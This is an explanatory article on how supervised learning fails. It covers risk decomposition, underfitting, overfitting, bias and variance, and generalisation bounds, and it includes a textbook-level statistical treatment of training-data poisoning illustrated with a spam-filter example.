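# How supervised learning fails: underfitting, overfitting and poisoned training data

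## How a model learns from labelled examples, and three ways it can go wrong

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program works out a rule from examples that come with the right answer. Each example pairs an input, such as the text of an email, with a label, such as "spam" or "not spam". A learning algorithm uses many of these pairs to build a model, a function that predicts the label of a new input. Spam filters work this way, as do many credit-scoring systems and programs that read medical images.

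A model trained this way can fail in three different ways. Underfitting means the model misses a pattern it could have learned. Overfitting means it learns accidental details of its examples along with the pattern, which makes it less accurate on new cases. Data poisoning means someone deliberately tampered with the examples, and the model learns, often faithfully, what the attacker put there. Underfitting and overfitting are old statistical problems with a shared mathematical description, which doesn't cover poisoning.

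### From examples to a rule

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines classification as the task in which labels are separate categories, and regression as the task in which they are continuous numbers. Sorting email into spam and not spam is classification, while estimating a house's sale price from its floor area, age and postcode is regression.

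Either way, the algorithm needs a measure of how wrong a prediction is, called the loss. The simplest loss for classification is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Regression commonly uses the squared difference, so an estimate £40,000 off the sale price has four times the loss of one £20,000 off.

What the user of a model cares about is the loss on cases that have not come up yet. The standard way of writing this down, which von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, explain for non-specialists, supposes that inputs and labels come together from some probability distribution $P$. For the spam filter, $P$ describes the whole stream of email that might ever arrive, with its labels. Write $f$ for the model and $\ell$ for the loss. The expected loss on new data is then

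$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

Nobody can calculate this number, because nobody knows $P$. What anyone can calculate is the average loss on the training set, the $n$ labelled examples $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$ to which the algorithm fits the model:

$$R_n(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

Researchers call $R$ the risk and $R_n$ the empirical risk. With the 0-or-1 loss, $R$ is the share of all future emails that the filter gets wrong, and $R_n$ is the share of training emails that it gets wrong.

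Training is then a search. The designer fixes a model class $F$, the set of rules from which the algorithm may choose: all straight-line formulas in floor area and age, say, or all the functions that a neural network of a given size can compute. Empirical risk minimisation is the principle of taking the rule in $F$ with the lowest average training loss,

$$f_n = \arg\min_{f\in F} R_n(f).$$

The restriction to a class matters because an algorithm free to choose any function could choose one that stores every training email with its label and answers "not spam" to everything else. That function has zero training loss (unless the same email appears twice with different labels) but is useless as a filter. Bottou and Bousquet note in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* that the classical results support the principle only if the class is restrictive enough.

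The training error is the finished model's average loss on the training data. To estimate the expected loss, practitioners hold back a test set of labelled examples not used in fitting, and the average loss on those is the test error. The generalisation gap is the error on new data minus the training error. A model can have a small gap and still perform poorly. For example, a filter that lets every email through has almost no gap, since it misses spam at about the same rate in training and afterwards. As von Luxburg and Schölkopf point out, good generalisation in this sense means only that the training error is a good estimate of the true error.

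They illustrate the choice a learner faces with a physics experiment that measures the force needed to drag objects of different weights over a rough surface. The points lie nearly on a straight line. A wiggly curve through every point has zero training error, while a straight line misses most points slightly. If the true relation is the line, the curve will predict badly between the points, and vice versa. The measurements alone can't show which is true. Most physicists would pick the line because they think the points are unlikely to fall so close to one by chance. That judgement comes from outside the data, and every choice of model class involves a similar one.

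### Where a trained model's error comes from

Some error is there before any learning starts. People who label email by hand make slips, and two identical houses can sell for different prices because one buyer was in a hurry. Categories also overlap. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf use the task of guessing someone's sex from their height: if 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are men, then the best possible guess at that height is wrong 40% of the time, however much data the learner has. The rule that always gives the likelier answer is the Bayes classifier, and its expected loss is the floor for every model that sees only those inputs. (A better input can lower the floor. Add shoe size to height and the groups overlap less.)

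Everything above the floor is, at least in principle, avoidable, and it splits into three pieces. Call the best possible rule $f^*$, the best rule within the model class $f_F^*$, the rule with the lowest training loss $f_n$ as before, and the model that the training procedure really returns $\tilde f$. Following Bottou and Bousquet, but keeping the floor in view, the expected loss of the model in hand is

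$$R(\tilde f) = \underbrace{R(f^*)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{R(f_F^*)-R(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{R(f_n)-R(f_F^*)}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{R(\tilde f)-R(f_n)}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

The sum is exact because the intermediate terms cancel. Approximation error arises because the class is limited. For example, if house prices rise steeply near a railway station and then level off, no straight-line formula in distance can fit them. Estimation error arises because the sample is finite. The algorithm picks the rule that does best on these $n$ examples, and it would have picked a different rule with other examples. Optimisation error arises because training usually makes many small adjustments to the model's parameters and has to stop before it reaches the exact minimum.

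Suppose the ideal filter errs on 2% of email because those messages are ambiguous or badly labelled. The best filter in the chosen class errs on 5%, the one with the lowest training loss errs on 9%, and the one training produced errs on 10%. That 10% consists of 2 points of noise, 3 of approximation error, 4 of estimation error and 1 of optimisation error. Collecting more email can reduce the estimation error but not the approximation error.

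Underfitting corresponds to the approximation error. It also corresponds to the optimisation error when training stops too soon to pick up a pattern the model could have represented. Overfitting is the estimation error, where the chosen rule is worse than the best one available because it fitted chance features of the training sample. *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) gives the usual account, in which a larger model class lowers the approximation error but can raise the estimation error through overfitting, while more data lowers the estimation error. Many textbooks give a similar account in terms of bias and variance. These are closely related to approximation and estimation error, but *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) cautions that they are not the same quantities.

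The optimisation term can be negative. A better search for the minimum often gives a better model, but $f_n$ minimises the training loss, not the expected loss, so a model that stops short of it may happen to do better on new data. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids negative values by measuring optimisation error on the training loss, where it can never fall below zero, but this makes its version of the split an upper bound, not an exact sum. Bottou and Bousquet draw a practical lesson from the loose link between training loss and expected loss. When computing time is scarce and examples are plentiful, a rough search over many examples can beat an exact search over few, so some of the worst algorithms for finding a minimum are among the best for learning.

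A developer working on a real system sees only a training error and a test error, and has to infer these four numbers from them. Theory helps only partly. Much of the analysis that Jiao and colleagues review sets the optimisation error to zero, and the guarantees they present for all three avoidable parts rely on a specially structured network and a particular training method. The split is best used to consider which repair could help.

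### What the guarantees take for granted

Why should a low training loss say anything about new data at all? The argument is short, and it shows where poisoning gets in. Take the estimation error of $f_n$ and insert the two training losses:

$$R(f_n)-R(f_F^*) = \big[R(f_n)-R_n(f_n)\big] + \big[R_n(f_n)-R_n(f_F^*)\big] + \big[R_n(f_F^*)-R(f_F^*)\big].$$

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because $f_n$ has the lowest training loss in the class. Each outer bracket is the difference between one model's training loss and its expected loss. So the estimation error is at most twice the largest such difference, in absolute value, for any model in the class. For linear models with $d$ adjustable parameters, Bottou and Bousquet bound the average size of that largest difference by a quantity proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, so four times as many examples halve the bound. They add that this rate is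 pessimistic in many important cases, and that under suitable conditions the error can shrink almost in proportion to $1/n$.

The first bracket is the generalisation gap. The last bracket averages to zero over many training sets, since $f_F^*$ does not depend on the sample. So the estimation error is, on average, no larger than the gap, which is one reason people who worry about overfitting watch the gap closely.

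All of this depends on the discrepancy shrinking as $n$ grows, which in turn depends on where the examples come from. The usual guarantees assume that the training examples are independent draws from one fixed $P$, the same source as the cases the model will handle later, and that nobody chose the examples to mislead. Strictly speaking, the first assumption already excludes tampering, but the two fail in such different ways that it is useful to state them separately.

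The same-source assumption allows $P$ to have any shape and to include wrong labels, as von Luxburg and Schölkopf stress. It is still a strong assumption. A large collection of digits in many people's handwriting satisfies it well enough, but it fails in drug discovery. Testing a compound is expensive, so chemists test only the ones they think are promising, and the labelled compounds are not a fair sample of those a model will have to make predictions about. The assumption also fails when the world changes after training.

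Data poisoning breaks the assumption that nobody chose the training examples to mislead the model. The attacker inserts or alters examples before or during training, and the resulting model is faulty. This differs from an adversarial input, where the attacker leaves the trained model unchanged and alters an input until the prediction changes.

Suppose an attacker controls a fixed share $q$ of the training set. As $n$ grows, the average training loss of a model no longer approaches $R(f)$. It approaches

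$$(1-q)\,R(f) + q\,A(f),$$

where $A(f)$ is the model's average loss on the attacker's examples. The algorithm goes on minimising, correctly, a quantity that is no longer the one anybody wanted. More data of the same mixture only makes it more certain of the wrong answer.

Poisoned data can make a model fail even when the learner does nothing wrong. Suppose a company trains a spam filter on 10,000 genuine emails, including 500 invoices from one supplier, all correctly labelled "not spam". An attacker adds 501 lookalike invoices labelled "spam", which make up less than 5% of the resulting training set. Invoices of this type are now labelled "spam" one more time than "not spam", so the rule with the lowest training loss sends them all to the spam folder and is wrong on 5% of the company's genuine mail. This happens even though the model class contained the correct rule, so there is no approximation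 error, the search found the exact minimum, and there were plenty of examples.

Replacing the majority vote with another algorithm would not solve the problem. If the attacker had added one fewer false invoice, the labels would be tied at 500 each. The training set would be the same if the invoices really were spam and the attacker had added 500 copies labelled "not spam". An algorithm that has only this training set can't tell which case is true, so whatever it decides about invoices, it is wrong in one of them. For a group that makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of genuine cases, the labels tie when poisoned examples make up a share $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ of the training set, which here is 500 out of 10,500, or about 4.8%. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* uses the same expression as the limit on how much malicious noise a learner can tolerate if its error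 is to stay below $\varepsilon$. Close to that limit, choosing the rule with the fewest errors on the sample requires a number of examples that grows at least with the inverse square of the remaining distance.

Random labelling mistakes do far less harm than poisoned labels at the same rate, because an attacker can concentrate the wrong labels in one place. If clerks mislabel 5% of all emails at random, about 25 of the 500 invoices carry the wrong label and 475 the right one, so the correct label keeps its majority. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) reports that many efficient algorithms can be modified to learn to any desired accuracy despite random label errors at any rate safely below one half, whereas under adversarial noise the noise rate is essentially the lowest error any algorithm can reach.

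That floor goes back to Kearns and Li, who objected in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* to the "idealized assumption" that a learner always receives untainted examples. In their model, each example is genuine with a fixed probability and otherwise comes from an adversary with unlimited computing power, who knows the correct rule, the data's distribution and the internal state of the learning algorithm. This is a worst case, and the owner of a real filter usually has more to go on than the training set, such as who sent an email and when. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who first studied this kind of error, had suspected that learning might be feasible only when such errors are very rare. Kearns and Li saw some of their results as formally confirming that suspicion. They also found some reason for hope, since several of their algorithms cope with errors of any kind, provided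 someone can reliably keep the share of bad examples small.

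## Underfitting: when the model misses the pattern

An underfitted model usually does badly on both its training set and new cases, so underfitting is often easier to spot than overfitting. A small regression problem illustrates the main causes.

### Four ways to miss a curve

A rule of thumb for drivers gives the braking distance in metres as the speed in km/h, divided by ten and then squared. Suppose the rule is exact and the training set has five braking tests. If the designer allows only straight lines, minimising the squared error gives a distance of 1.2 times the speed minus 28.

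| Speed (km/h) | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distance (m) | 4 | 16 | 36 | 64 | 100 |
| Line's prediction (m) | −4 | 20 | 44 | 68 | 92 |
| True minus predicted (m) | 8 | −4 | −8 | −4 | 8 |

The line predicts a negative braking distance for a car at 20 km/h. Its predictions are also too low at both ends of the speed range and too high in the middle. Pure noise would scatter the errors, so this pattern means there is something left to learn. More tests would not help, because even with thousands spread evenly between 20 and 100 km/h, the mean squared error of the best line settles at about 23, while a rule that uses the squared speed gets zero.

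A missing input feature causes a different kind of error, which a more flexible model can't fix. Suppose half the tests took place on wet roads, where the distance doubles, and nobody recorded the weather. At 100 km/h the car now needs either 100 or 200 metres to stop. The best single prediction is 150, which is wrong by 50 every time. The error breakdown in the previous section counts this as noise, because it defines noise as the error that remains after making the best possible prediction from the inputs the model is given. Someone who could have recorded the weather would reasonably call it underfitting. Fixing it requires adding the weather to the data.

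Too much regularisation can spoil even the right model class. (Regularisation is any constraint or penalty that steers training towards simpler or more stable models, and it is a standard remedy for overfitting.) Let $z$ be the squared-speed feature, so that the correct rule is $y = a + bz$ with $a=0$ and $b=1$. Training with a penalty on $b$ minimises

$$\sum_i (y_i - a - b z_i)^2 + \lambda b^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad b = \frac{S}{S+\lambda},\quad S=\sum_i (z_i-\bar z)^2 = 5984.$$

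A penalty weight $\lambda$ equal to $S$ halves the coefficient. The model then predicts 24 metres at 20 km/h and 72 metres at 100 km/h, because the penalty has pulled every prediction halfway towards the average of 44 metres.

Stopping training too early has nearly the same effect. Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. If $b$ starts at zero and each step closes a tenth of the remaining distance to 1, then after seven steps $b$ is 0.52, almost exactly its value under the heavy penalty.

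### Reading a learning curve

A learning curve plots training error and test error against the number of training examples. With few examples, a model can often fit all of them closely and still do badly on new cases. As examples are added, the training error usually rises, because there is more to fit, and the test error falls. If the two curves converge at a high error, the model is probably underfitting. For the spam filter of the previous section, with 2 percentage points of noise and 3 of approximation error, both curves would approach 5% if the search for the minimum were perfect. Once they were close to that level, more email of the same kind would hardly help, because little estimation error would be left.

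Whether an error rate is high depends on what it is compared with. A filter stuck at 5% error underfits if people sorting the same email err on 2%, but may not if they also err on 5%. Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, compare the model with a predictor that always outputs zero, and call it underfitted when it does worse on both training and test data. They admit that this is more extreme than ordinary usage.

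They also construct a case in which a high training error is harmless. Every training input contains the same weak signal alongside a much larger irrelevant part that differs between examples. To give the signal its proper weight, a linear model has to amplify the irrelevant parts too, which ruins its predictions on the training examples. New inputs barely overlap with those irrelevant parts, so the model can still predict them well. With one training example, a signal variance of 100 and 1,000 irrelevant directions, their formulas give the best model a test error of 0.09 and a training error of 81, on a scale where always predicting zero scores 1 on both. The setting is artificial, but it shows that a high training error alone doesn't establish underfitting.

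Learning curves can also mislead. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves for classification, reports that violations of the usual assumptions of steady improvement and diminishing returns are significant and, for particular learning algorithms, frequent. A flat stretch between two sample sizes is therefore weak evidence that more data won't help.

### Underfitting behind a good average

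All these errors are averages over all cases, and an average error can be low while the model underfits a small group. The clearest measurements of this come from differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can influence the model. The common method computes each example's gradient (how the parameters should change to fit that example better), clips it to a maximum length and adds random noise.

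Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, compared ordinary and differentially private training on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They cut the number of 8s in the training set from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of each other digit. Ordinary training reached 97% accuracy on 8s and 99% on 2s, while private training reached 77% on 8s and 98% on 2s. Because 8s made up under 1% of the training set, the 20-point loss on 8s would lower overall accuracy by less than 0.2 points if new digits came in the same proportions.

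The 8s were learnable, since ordinary training had learned them. A random batch of 256 examples contained only two or three 8s, and the model needed large corrections from those few. Clipping shortened the corrections, and the noise then outweighed them. After 60 passes through the data, the average gradient for 8s before clipping still had a length of 110, compared with 11 for the well-represented digits, so the model still had much to learn about the 8s. Longer training did not close the gap. Clipping and noise are both standard regularisation techniques, and either one alone reduced accuracy on 8s to 93%, while accuracy on the common digits stayed at about 99%.

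Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar losses of accuracy for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African-American English. Group size did not fully explain the losses, since the private model did well on reptiles even though they were relatively rare in a set of nature photographs.

Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, compared private and ordinary networks on six datasets and found that privacy significantly widened the accuracy gap between groups on four. Earlier researchers had suggested that the gap comes mainly from reusing training settings chosen for ordinary models. When Demelius and colleagues chose settings specifically for private training, the gap narrowed on one of the four datasets, the extra disparity disappeared on another, and the other two showed no significant improvement.

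Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, offer the best counter-evidence. They took networks already trained on millions of everyday images and trained them further on chest X-rays. On one X-ray collection, the private model had an AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) of 89.24%, compared with 89.97% for the ordinary model. Private models also did not show systematically larger gaps between patients of different age, sex and race. This may be because a network with good visual features has less left to learn through the noise. Pretraining can't be the full explanation, though, because the face classifier with the widened gap also started from a pretrained network. The studies also used different measures, and on one of their datasets Demelius and colleagues found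 a wider gap in accuracy but not in AUC.

### Simple features first

When training stops early, the patterns it misses are not a random selection. Consider the smallest possible two-layer network, in which one number $a$ multiplies the input and another, $b$, multiplies the result. If the correct coefficient is $s$ and the loss is $\tfrac12(s-ab)^2$, gradient descent with very small steps follows

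$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s-ab).$$

If $a$ and $b$ start at the same tiny positive value, $ab$ is negligible at first, so both grow like $e^{st}$, where $s$ is the strength of the pattern. The time they take to reach a noticeable size is proportional to $1/s$, so a pattern half as strong takes twice as long to appear. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) generalizes this to two-layer linear networks, where training from small initial values learns the components of the data one at a time, strongest first. A developer who stops training after one component is learned but before the next gets a model that almost entirely lacks the weaker one.

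Experiments show a similar order in the nonlinear networks used in practice. *Position* (2026) reviews evidence that networks first learn how the average inputs of the classes differ, then how features vary together, and only later subtler statistics. They also tend to learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. The paper cautions that networks may learn simple patterns first because those patterns occur disproportionately often in the training data, rather than because they are simple. Under either explanation, networks are likely to learn a pattern late if it matters only for a small group.

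The order in which a network learns components also depends on the training method. Muon, a newer alternative to ordinary gradient descent, learns all components in parallel in its idealised form. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, show that linear networks learn this way with Muon when every step uses the whole training set, but that the noise from small batches makes them learn components one at a time again.

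A model may fail to learn a useful pattern even after long training. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues, who joined a handwritten digit to a photograph in every image. One class paired a 0 with a car and the other paired a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to give the label. None of the networks they trained used the photographs, and neither larger networks nor regularisation changed that. A learning curve can't reveal the missed pattern, because the model can predict the labels from the digits alone until the digits stop matching the labels.

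### Underfitting or unpredictability?

High error on both training and test data can also mean that the inputs don't determine the answer. It is hard to tell whether that was true in the Fragile Families Challenge. Its organisers used a study that had followed thousands of American children from birth, and asked researchers to predict six outcomes at age 15 from data collected up to age 9. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that 160 teams built models, and the best were only slightly better than a simple benchmark, a regression on four variables that an expert had picked. For school grades, teams had 12,942 features on 2,121 training cases. The best model reached an $R^2$ of 0.19 on held-out children, where 0 is no better than always predicting the average and 1 is perfect.

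Poor choice of technique is an unlikely explanation. Salganik and colleagues found that the size of the error depended strongly on which family the models were predicting and only weakly on the method. But all the teams worked with the same few thousand cases, so they may have shared a limitation. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, separate the two possibilities with an identity for the expected squared error:

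$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\hat f(X))^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big]}_{\text{irreducible error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(X)-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X])^2\big]}_{\text{learning error}}.$$

The irreducible part is the noise term from the previous section, which here is the spread of outcomes among people with identical recorded features. The learning part combines the three avoidable terms, so it includes overfitting as well as underfitting.

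Lundberg and colleagues then interviewed 40 of the families, deliberately including many whose children had done much better or worse than predicted. One boy with a predicted grade average of 3.15 reported 1.75. He had spent that term attending school online from the basement, where he often played video games, and his grades recovered once his mother brought him back upstairs. No survey at age 9 could have recorded that. Such stories illustrate how irreducible error arises but don't measure its size, and researchers can find some explanation for almost any surprise in a long interview. The researchers also expect considerable learning error. A linear model with even 1,000 features and all their pairwise combinations would have 500,500 coefficients to estimate.

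Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, extended the exercise to 484 outcomes from the same study, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median $R^2$ was 0.03, and the median gain over a regression on a single feature was 0.01. Height at age 15 was an exception. A regression on sex alone reached 0.33, and adding the child's height percentile at age 9 raised it to 0.62, matching the best complex model. The better score on held-out data showed that the one-feature regression had been underfitting. The result also shows that the procedure can find a strong pattern when one or two features carry it, but it is much weaker evidence about patterns spread thinly over hundreds of features.

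The most direct test is to repeat the measurement with identical inputs. If ten braking tests at 60 km/h differ by only a metre, noise can't explain why the straight line misses by eight metres. This test is impossible for the children, because no two of them match on all 12,942 features. Researchers can instead add cases while keeping the same features, which lowers the learning error but not the irreducible error. If the test error of flexible models is still falling at the largest sample, some of that error was learnable. Researchers can also create an artificial outcome from the real features, with a known amount of noise, and see whether the same procedure recovers it from the same number of cases. If it doesn't, a poor score on the real outcome isn't evidence that the outcome is unpredictable.

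These tests can prove that a model underfits, but not that an outcome is unpredictable, because a better model or feature may still turn up. Cantrell and colleagues cite a study of births and adoptions in which data from a small survey gave better predictions than a far larger government registry, mainly because the survey included a question about whether people intended to have children. For school grades, the interviews by Lundberg and colleagues revealed no small set of questions that seemed likely to help as much.

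## Overfitting: when the model fits the noise

A straight line fitted to braking distances makes much the same mistakes whichever tests the designer uses, but an overfitted model's predictions change noticeably when the same kind of model is fitted to a new training set. With squared loss, the expected error is exactly the sum of the squared bias, which measures the consistent mistakes, the variance, which measures how much predictions change between training sets, and noise.

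### Bias and variance

Suppose the labels follow $y = f(x) + \varepsilon$, where $f(x)$ is the average label for input $x$ and $\varepsilon$ is noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Training on a set $D$ gives the model $\hat f_D$. Now imagine repeating the training with many sets of the same size, and write $\bar f(x)$ for the average of all the resulting predictions at $x$. The error of one model on a new case is then

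$$y - \hat f_D(x) = \big[y - f(x)\big] + \big[f(x) - \bar f(x)\big] + \big[\bar f(x) - \hat f_D(x)\big].$$

Square both sides and average over training sets and new labels. The middle bracket is a constant. The other two average to zero and are independent of each other, because the noise in a new label has nothing to do with the training set. All the cross terms therefore vanish, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f_D(x))^2\big] = \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\big(\bar f(x)-f(x)\big)^2}_{\text{bias squared}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f_D(x)-\bar f(x))^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

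The bias is the error of the average model, and the variance measures how far individual models scatter around that average. Suppose a type of house sells for £300,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about £10,000. If models trained on different samples predict £280,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about £30,000, then with prices in thousands of pounds the mean squared error is $10^2 + 20^2 + 30^2 = 1400$. The typical error is therefore about £37,000, and variance accounts for most of the squared error.

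*On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* credits this result to Geman and colleagues (1992), and *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes that it is not specific to linear models. *Machine Learning* (2025) gives the classical view that overfitting goes with high variance and underfitting with high bias. But the bias-variance split doesn't prove that lowering one of the two must raise the other, and some very large models don't show the trade-off.

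Classification error doesn't split as simply. Suppose an email is certainly spam, and 90% of the models trained on different samples call it spam. The usual prediction is right, so the bias is 0, and the error is all variance, the 10% of models that deviate from that prediction. If only 40% of the models recognise a harder spam email, the usual prediction is wrong and the bias is 1. The variance is now the 40% of models that get the email right, which reduces the error to $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), which uses this definition, notes that bias and variance can't be averaged separately over a dataset, because variance adds to the error on some examples and reduces it on others.

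Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, considers which losses can be split into a noise term that doesn't depend on the predictions, a variance term that doesn't depend on the labels, and a bias term that compares only a central label with a central prediction. He proves that, among continuous losses that are zero only for a perfect prediction, just one family can be split this way, however the terms are defined. Squared loss is the family's only symmetric member, up to a change of variables. The 0-or-1 loss can't be split this way. Cross-entropy, the loss that most neural classifiers minimise, can be (though *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* says otherwise), provided that the central prediction is a kind of geometric mean of the predicted probabilities instead of the ordinary average.

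### Fitting 10, 50 and 90 features to 100 examples

One case is simple enough to calculate in full. There are $n = 100$ training examples with $d$ independent Gaussian features each. The true rule is linear in those features, and the noise has variance 1. The designer fits a linear model by least squares, which is empirical risk minimisation with squared loss. The expected errors are

$$\text{training error} = 1 - \frac{d}{n}, \qquad \text{test error} = 1 + \frac{d}{n-d-1}.$$

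| Features $d$ | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 2.02 | 1.52 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 11.00 | 10.90 |

A model that matched the true rule exactly would have a training error and a test error of 1. As the number of features grows, the training error falls further below 1 and the test error rises further above it. The model class contains the true rule in every row, and least squares has no bias here, so any test error above 1 is due to variance.

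The noise in the 100 labels can be treated as a point in a space of 100 dimensions. The sets of labels that a linear model with $d$ features can reproduce exactly form a $d$-dimensional subspace, and least squares picks the point in that subspace closest to the actual labels. The part of the noise that lies in the subspace is indistinguishable from signal, so the model fits it too. Since the noise spreads evenly over all $n = 100$ directions, the model fits a share $d/n$ of it on average and leaves $1-d/n$ as training error.

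The absorbed noise shifts the model's predictions at the training inputs away from the true values by a mean square of $d/n$. With new labels at the same 100 inputs, the expected error would be $1 + d/n$, or 1.9 for 90 features. The rest of the rise to 11 comes from predicting at new inputs. With 90 features and 100 examples, some combinations of features hardly vary in the training set. The model estimates the effect of such a combination by dividing a small, noisy change in the labels by an even smaller change in the inputs, so the estimate can be far off. This adds little error at the training inputs, where the combination barely varies, but much more at new inputs, where it varies as much as any other.

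*Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives a short proof of the classical formula for the test error of a linear model with $d$ features, $n$ training examples and noise variance $\sigma^2$. If $X$ is the table of training inputs, the errors in the coefficients have covariance $\sigma^2(X^\top X)^{-1}$. For independent Gaussian features of variance 1, the average of $(X^\top X)^{-1}$ is the identity matrix divided by $n-d-1$. Multiplying by $\sigma^2$ and adding up the $d$ diagonal entries gives $\sigma^2 d/(n-d-1)$, and the test error is this plus the label noise $\sigma^2$. With $n=100$ and $\sigma^2=1$, the test error reaches 99 at $d=98$, and the formula breaks down at $d=99$ because the denominator is zero. Models with more features than examples behave differently.

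*Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) describes the gap in terms of "self-influence", which is how strongly each training label affects the model's own prediction for that example. In this example, raising one label by 1 raises its own fitted value by $d/n$ on average. If a label is wrong, the error shifts the model's prediction by a tenth of its size with 10 features and by nine tenths with 90. The 90-feature model is close to memorising its training set, so we would expect its training error to be low whether or not it had learned anything.

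These numbers don't depend much on the features being Gaussian. Patil and colleagues show that, as $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion, the gap approaches the same limit for a broad class of feature distributions. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, prove that for least squares the expected error at new inputs is never smaller than the error on new labels at the training inputs, whatever the feature distribution. In small samples, however, the formula can understate the error, as it did in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulations when features had heavy tails (occasional extreme values).

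### When it pays to leave out real information

High variance can make it worthwhile to leave out features that do carry information. Suppose 10 of the 50 features carry most of the signal, and the other 40 together contribute a signal with variance 0.5, half that of the noise. A model with only the 10 features can't use that signal, so it has a bias. It treats the missing part as extra noise, and its test error, from another formula in Sudjianto and Burakov, is

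$$1 + 0.5 + \frac{10\,(1+0.5)}{100-10-1} \approx 1.67,$$

compared with 2.02 for the full model. With 1,000 examples the order reverses, and the small model scores about 1.52 while the full model scores 1.05. The two draw level at 131 examples. So the right size for a model depends on how much data there is, and a model that was sensibly small for last year's data may underfit this year's.

The calculation assumes that the designer chose the 10 features before seeing the labels. Picking the 10 that look best on the same 100 examples is another way to fit noise, since some useless features will correlate with the labels by chance.

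### The price of choosing among many models

Choosing the best of many predictors can cause overfitting even if none of them is flexible. Suppose a thousand people each guess 100 yes-or-no labels by tossing a coin. Each has an expected error of 50%, but the luckiest will probably get about 66 right. Anyone who picks that person as the best predictor has overfitted, though none of the guessers learned anything from the data.

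How large this effect can be follows from two simple steps. For one classifier fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality says that the training error differs from the expected error by more than $\epsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. If there are $|H|$ candidates, the probability that this happens to at least one of them is at most $|H|$ times as large. Setting $2|H|e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$ equal to a small number $\delta$ and solving for $\epsilon$ gives the finite-class bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate satisfies

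$$|R(f) - R_n(f)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With a million candidates, 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 3 percentage points. For a single candidate it would be 1.4 points, so having a million times as many candidates only roughly doubles it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the logarithm of $|H|$ as the penalty for searching over the class. The bound is much smaller when some candidate is perfect and the algorithm returns one with no training errors. A classifier with true error $\epsilon$ classifies all $n$ examples correctly with probability at most $e^{-\epsilon n}$, and the same argument then limits the true error to 0.17%.

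The bound holds for every distribution of the data, so it is often loose. For the thousand coin-tossers it allows a gap of 23 points, while the luckiest one's gap is about 16. The bound also applies only if the list of candidates is fixed before anyone looks at the data.

The bound as it stands is useless for a class with infinitely many members, such as all straight lines in a plane. The remedy is to count labellings instead of models, because two lines that label every training point alike have the same training error. A class shatters a set of points if it can produce every possible labelling of them. Its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it can shatter. Lines can split the three corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but they can't shatter any set of four points. For example, no line separates one pair of opposite corners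 of a square from the other pair. Lines in a plane therefore have VC dimension 3.

Once a set is larger than the VC dimension, the number of possible labellings grows only like a power of the number of points. On 10,000 points, lines can produce at most about 167 billion of the $2^{10{,}000}$ conceivable labellings. This brings an infinite class back within reach of the counting argument, and the resulting bound on the gap is proportional to

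$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{VC dimension} + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, sets out the central theorem that training errors converge to expected errors across a whole class of rules, whatever the distribution, if and only if the class has finite VC dimension. He also warns against equating VC dimension with the number of parameters. The class of rules "positive where $\sin(\alpha x)$ is positive" has one parameter, $\alpha$, but infinite VC dimension, because a fast enough wave can match any labelling of suitably placed points.

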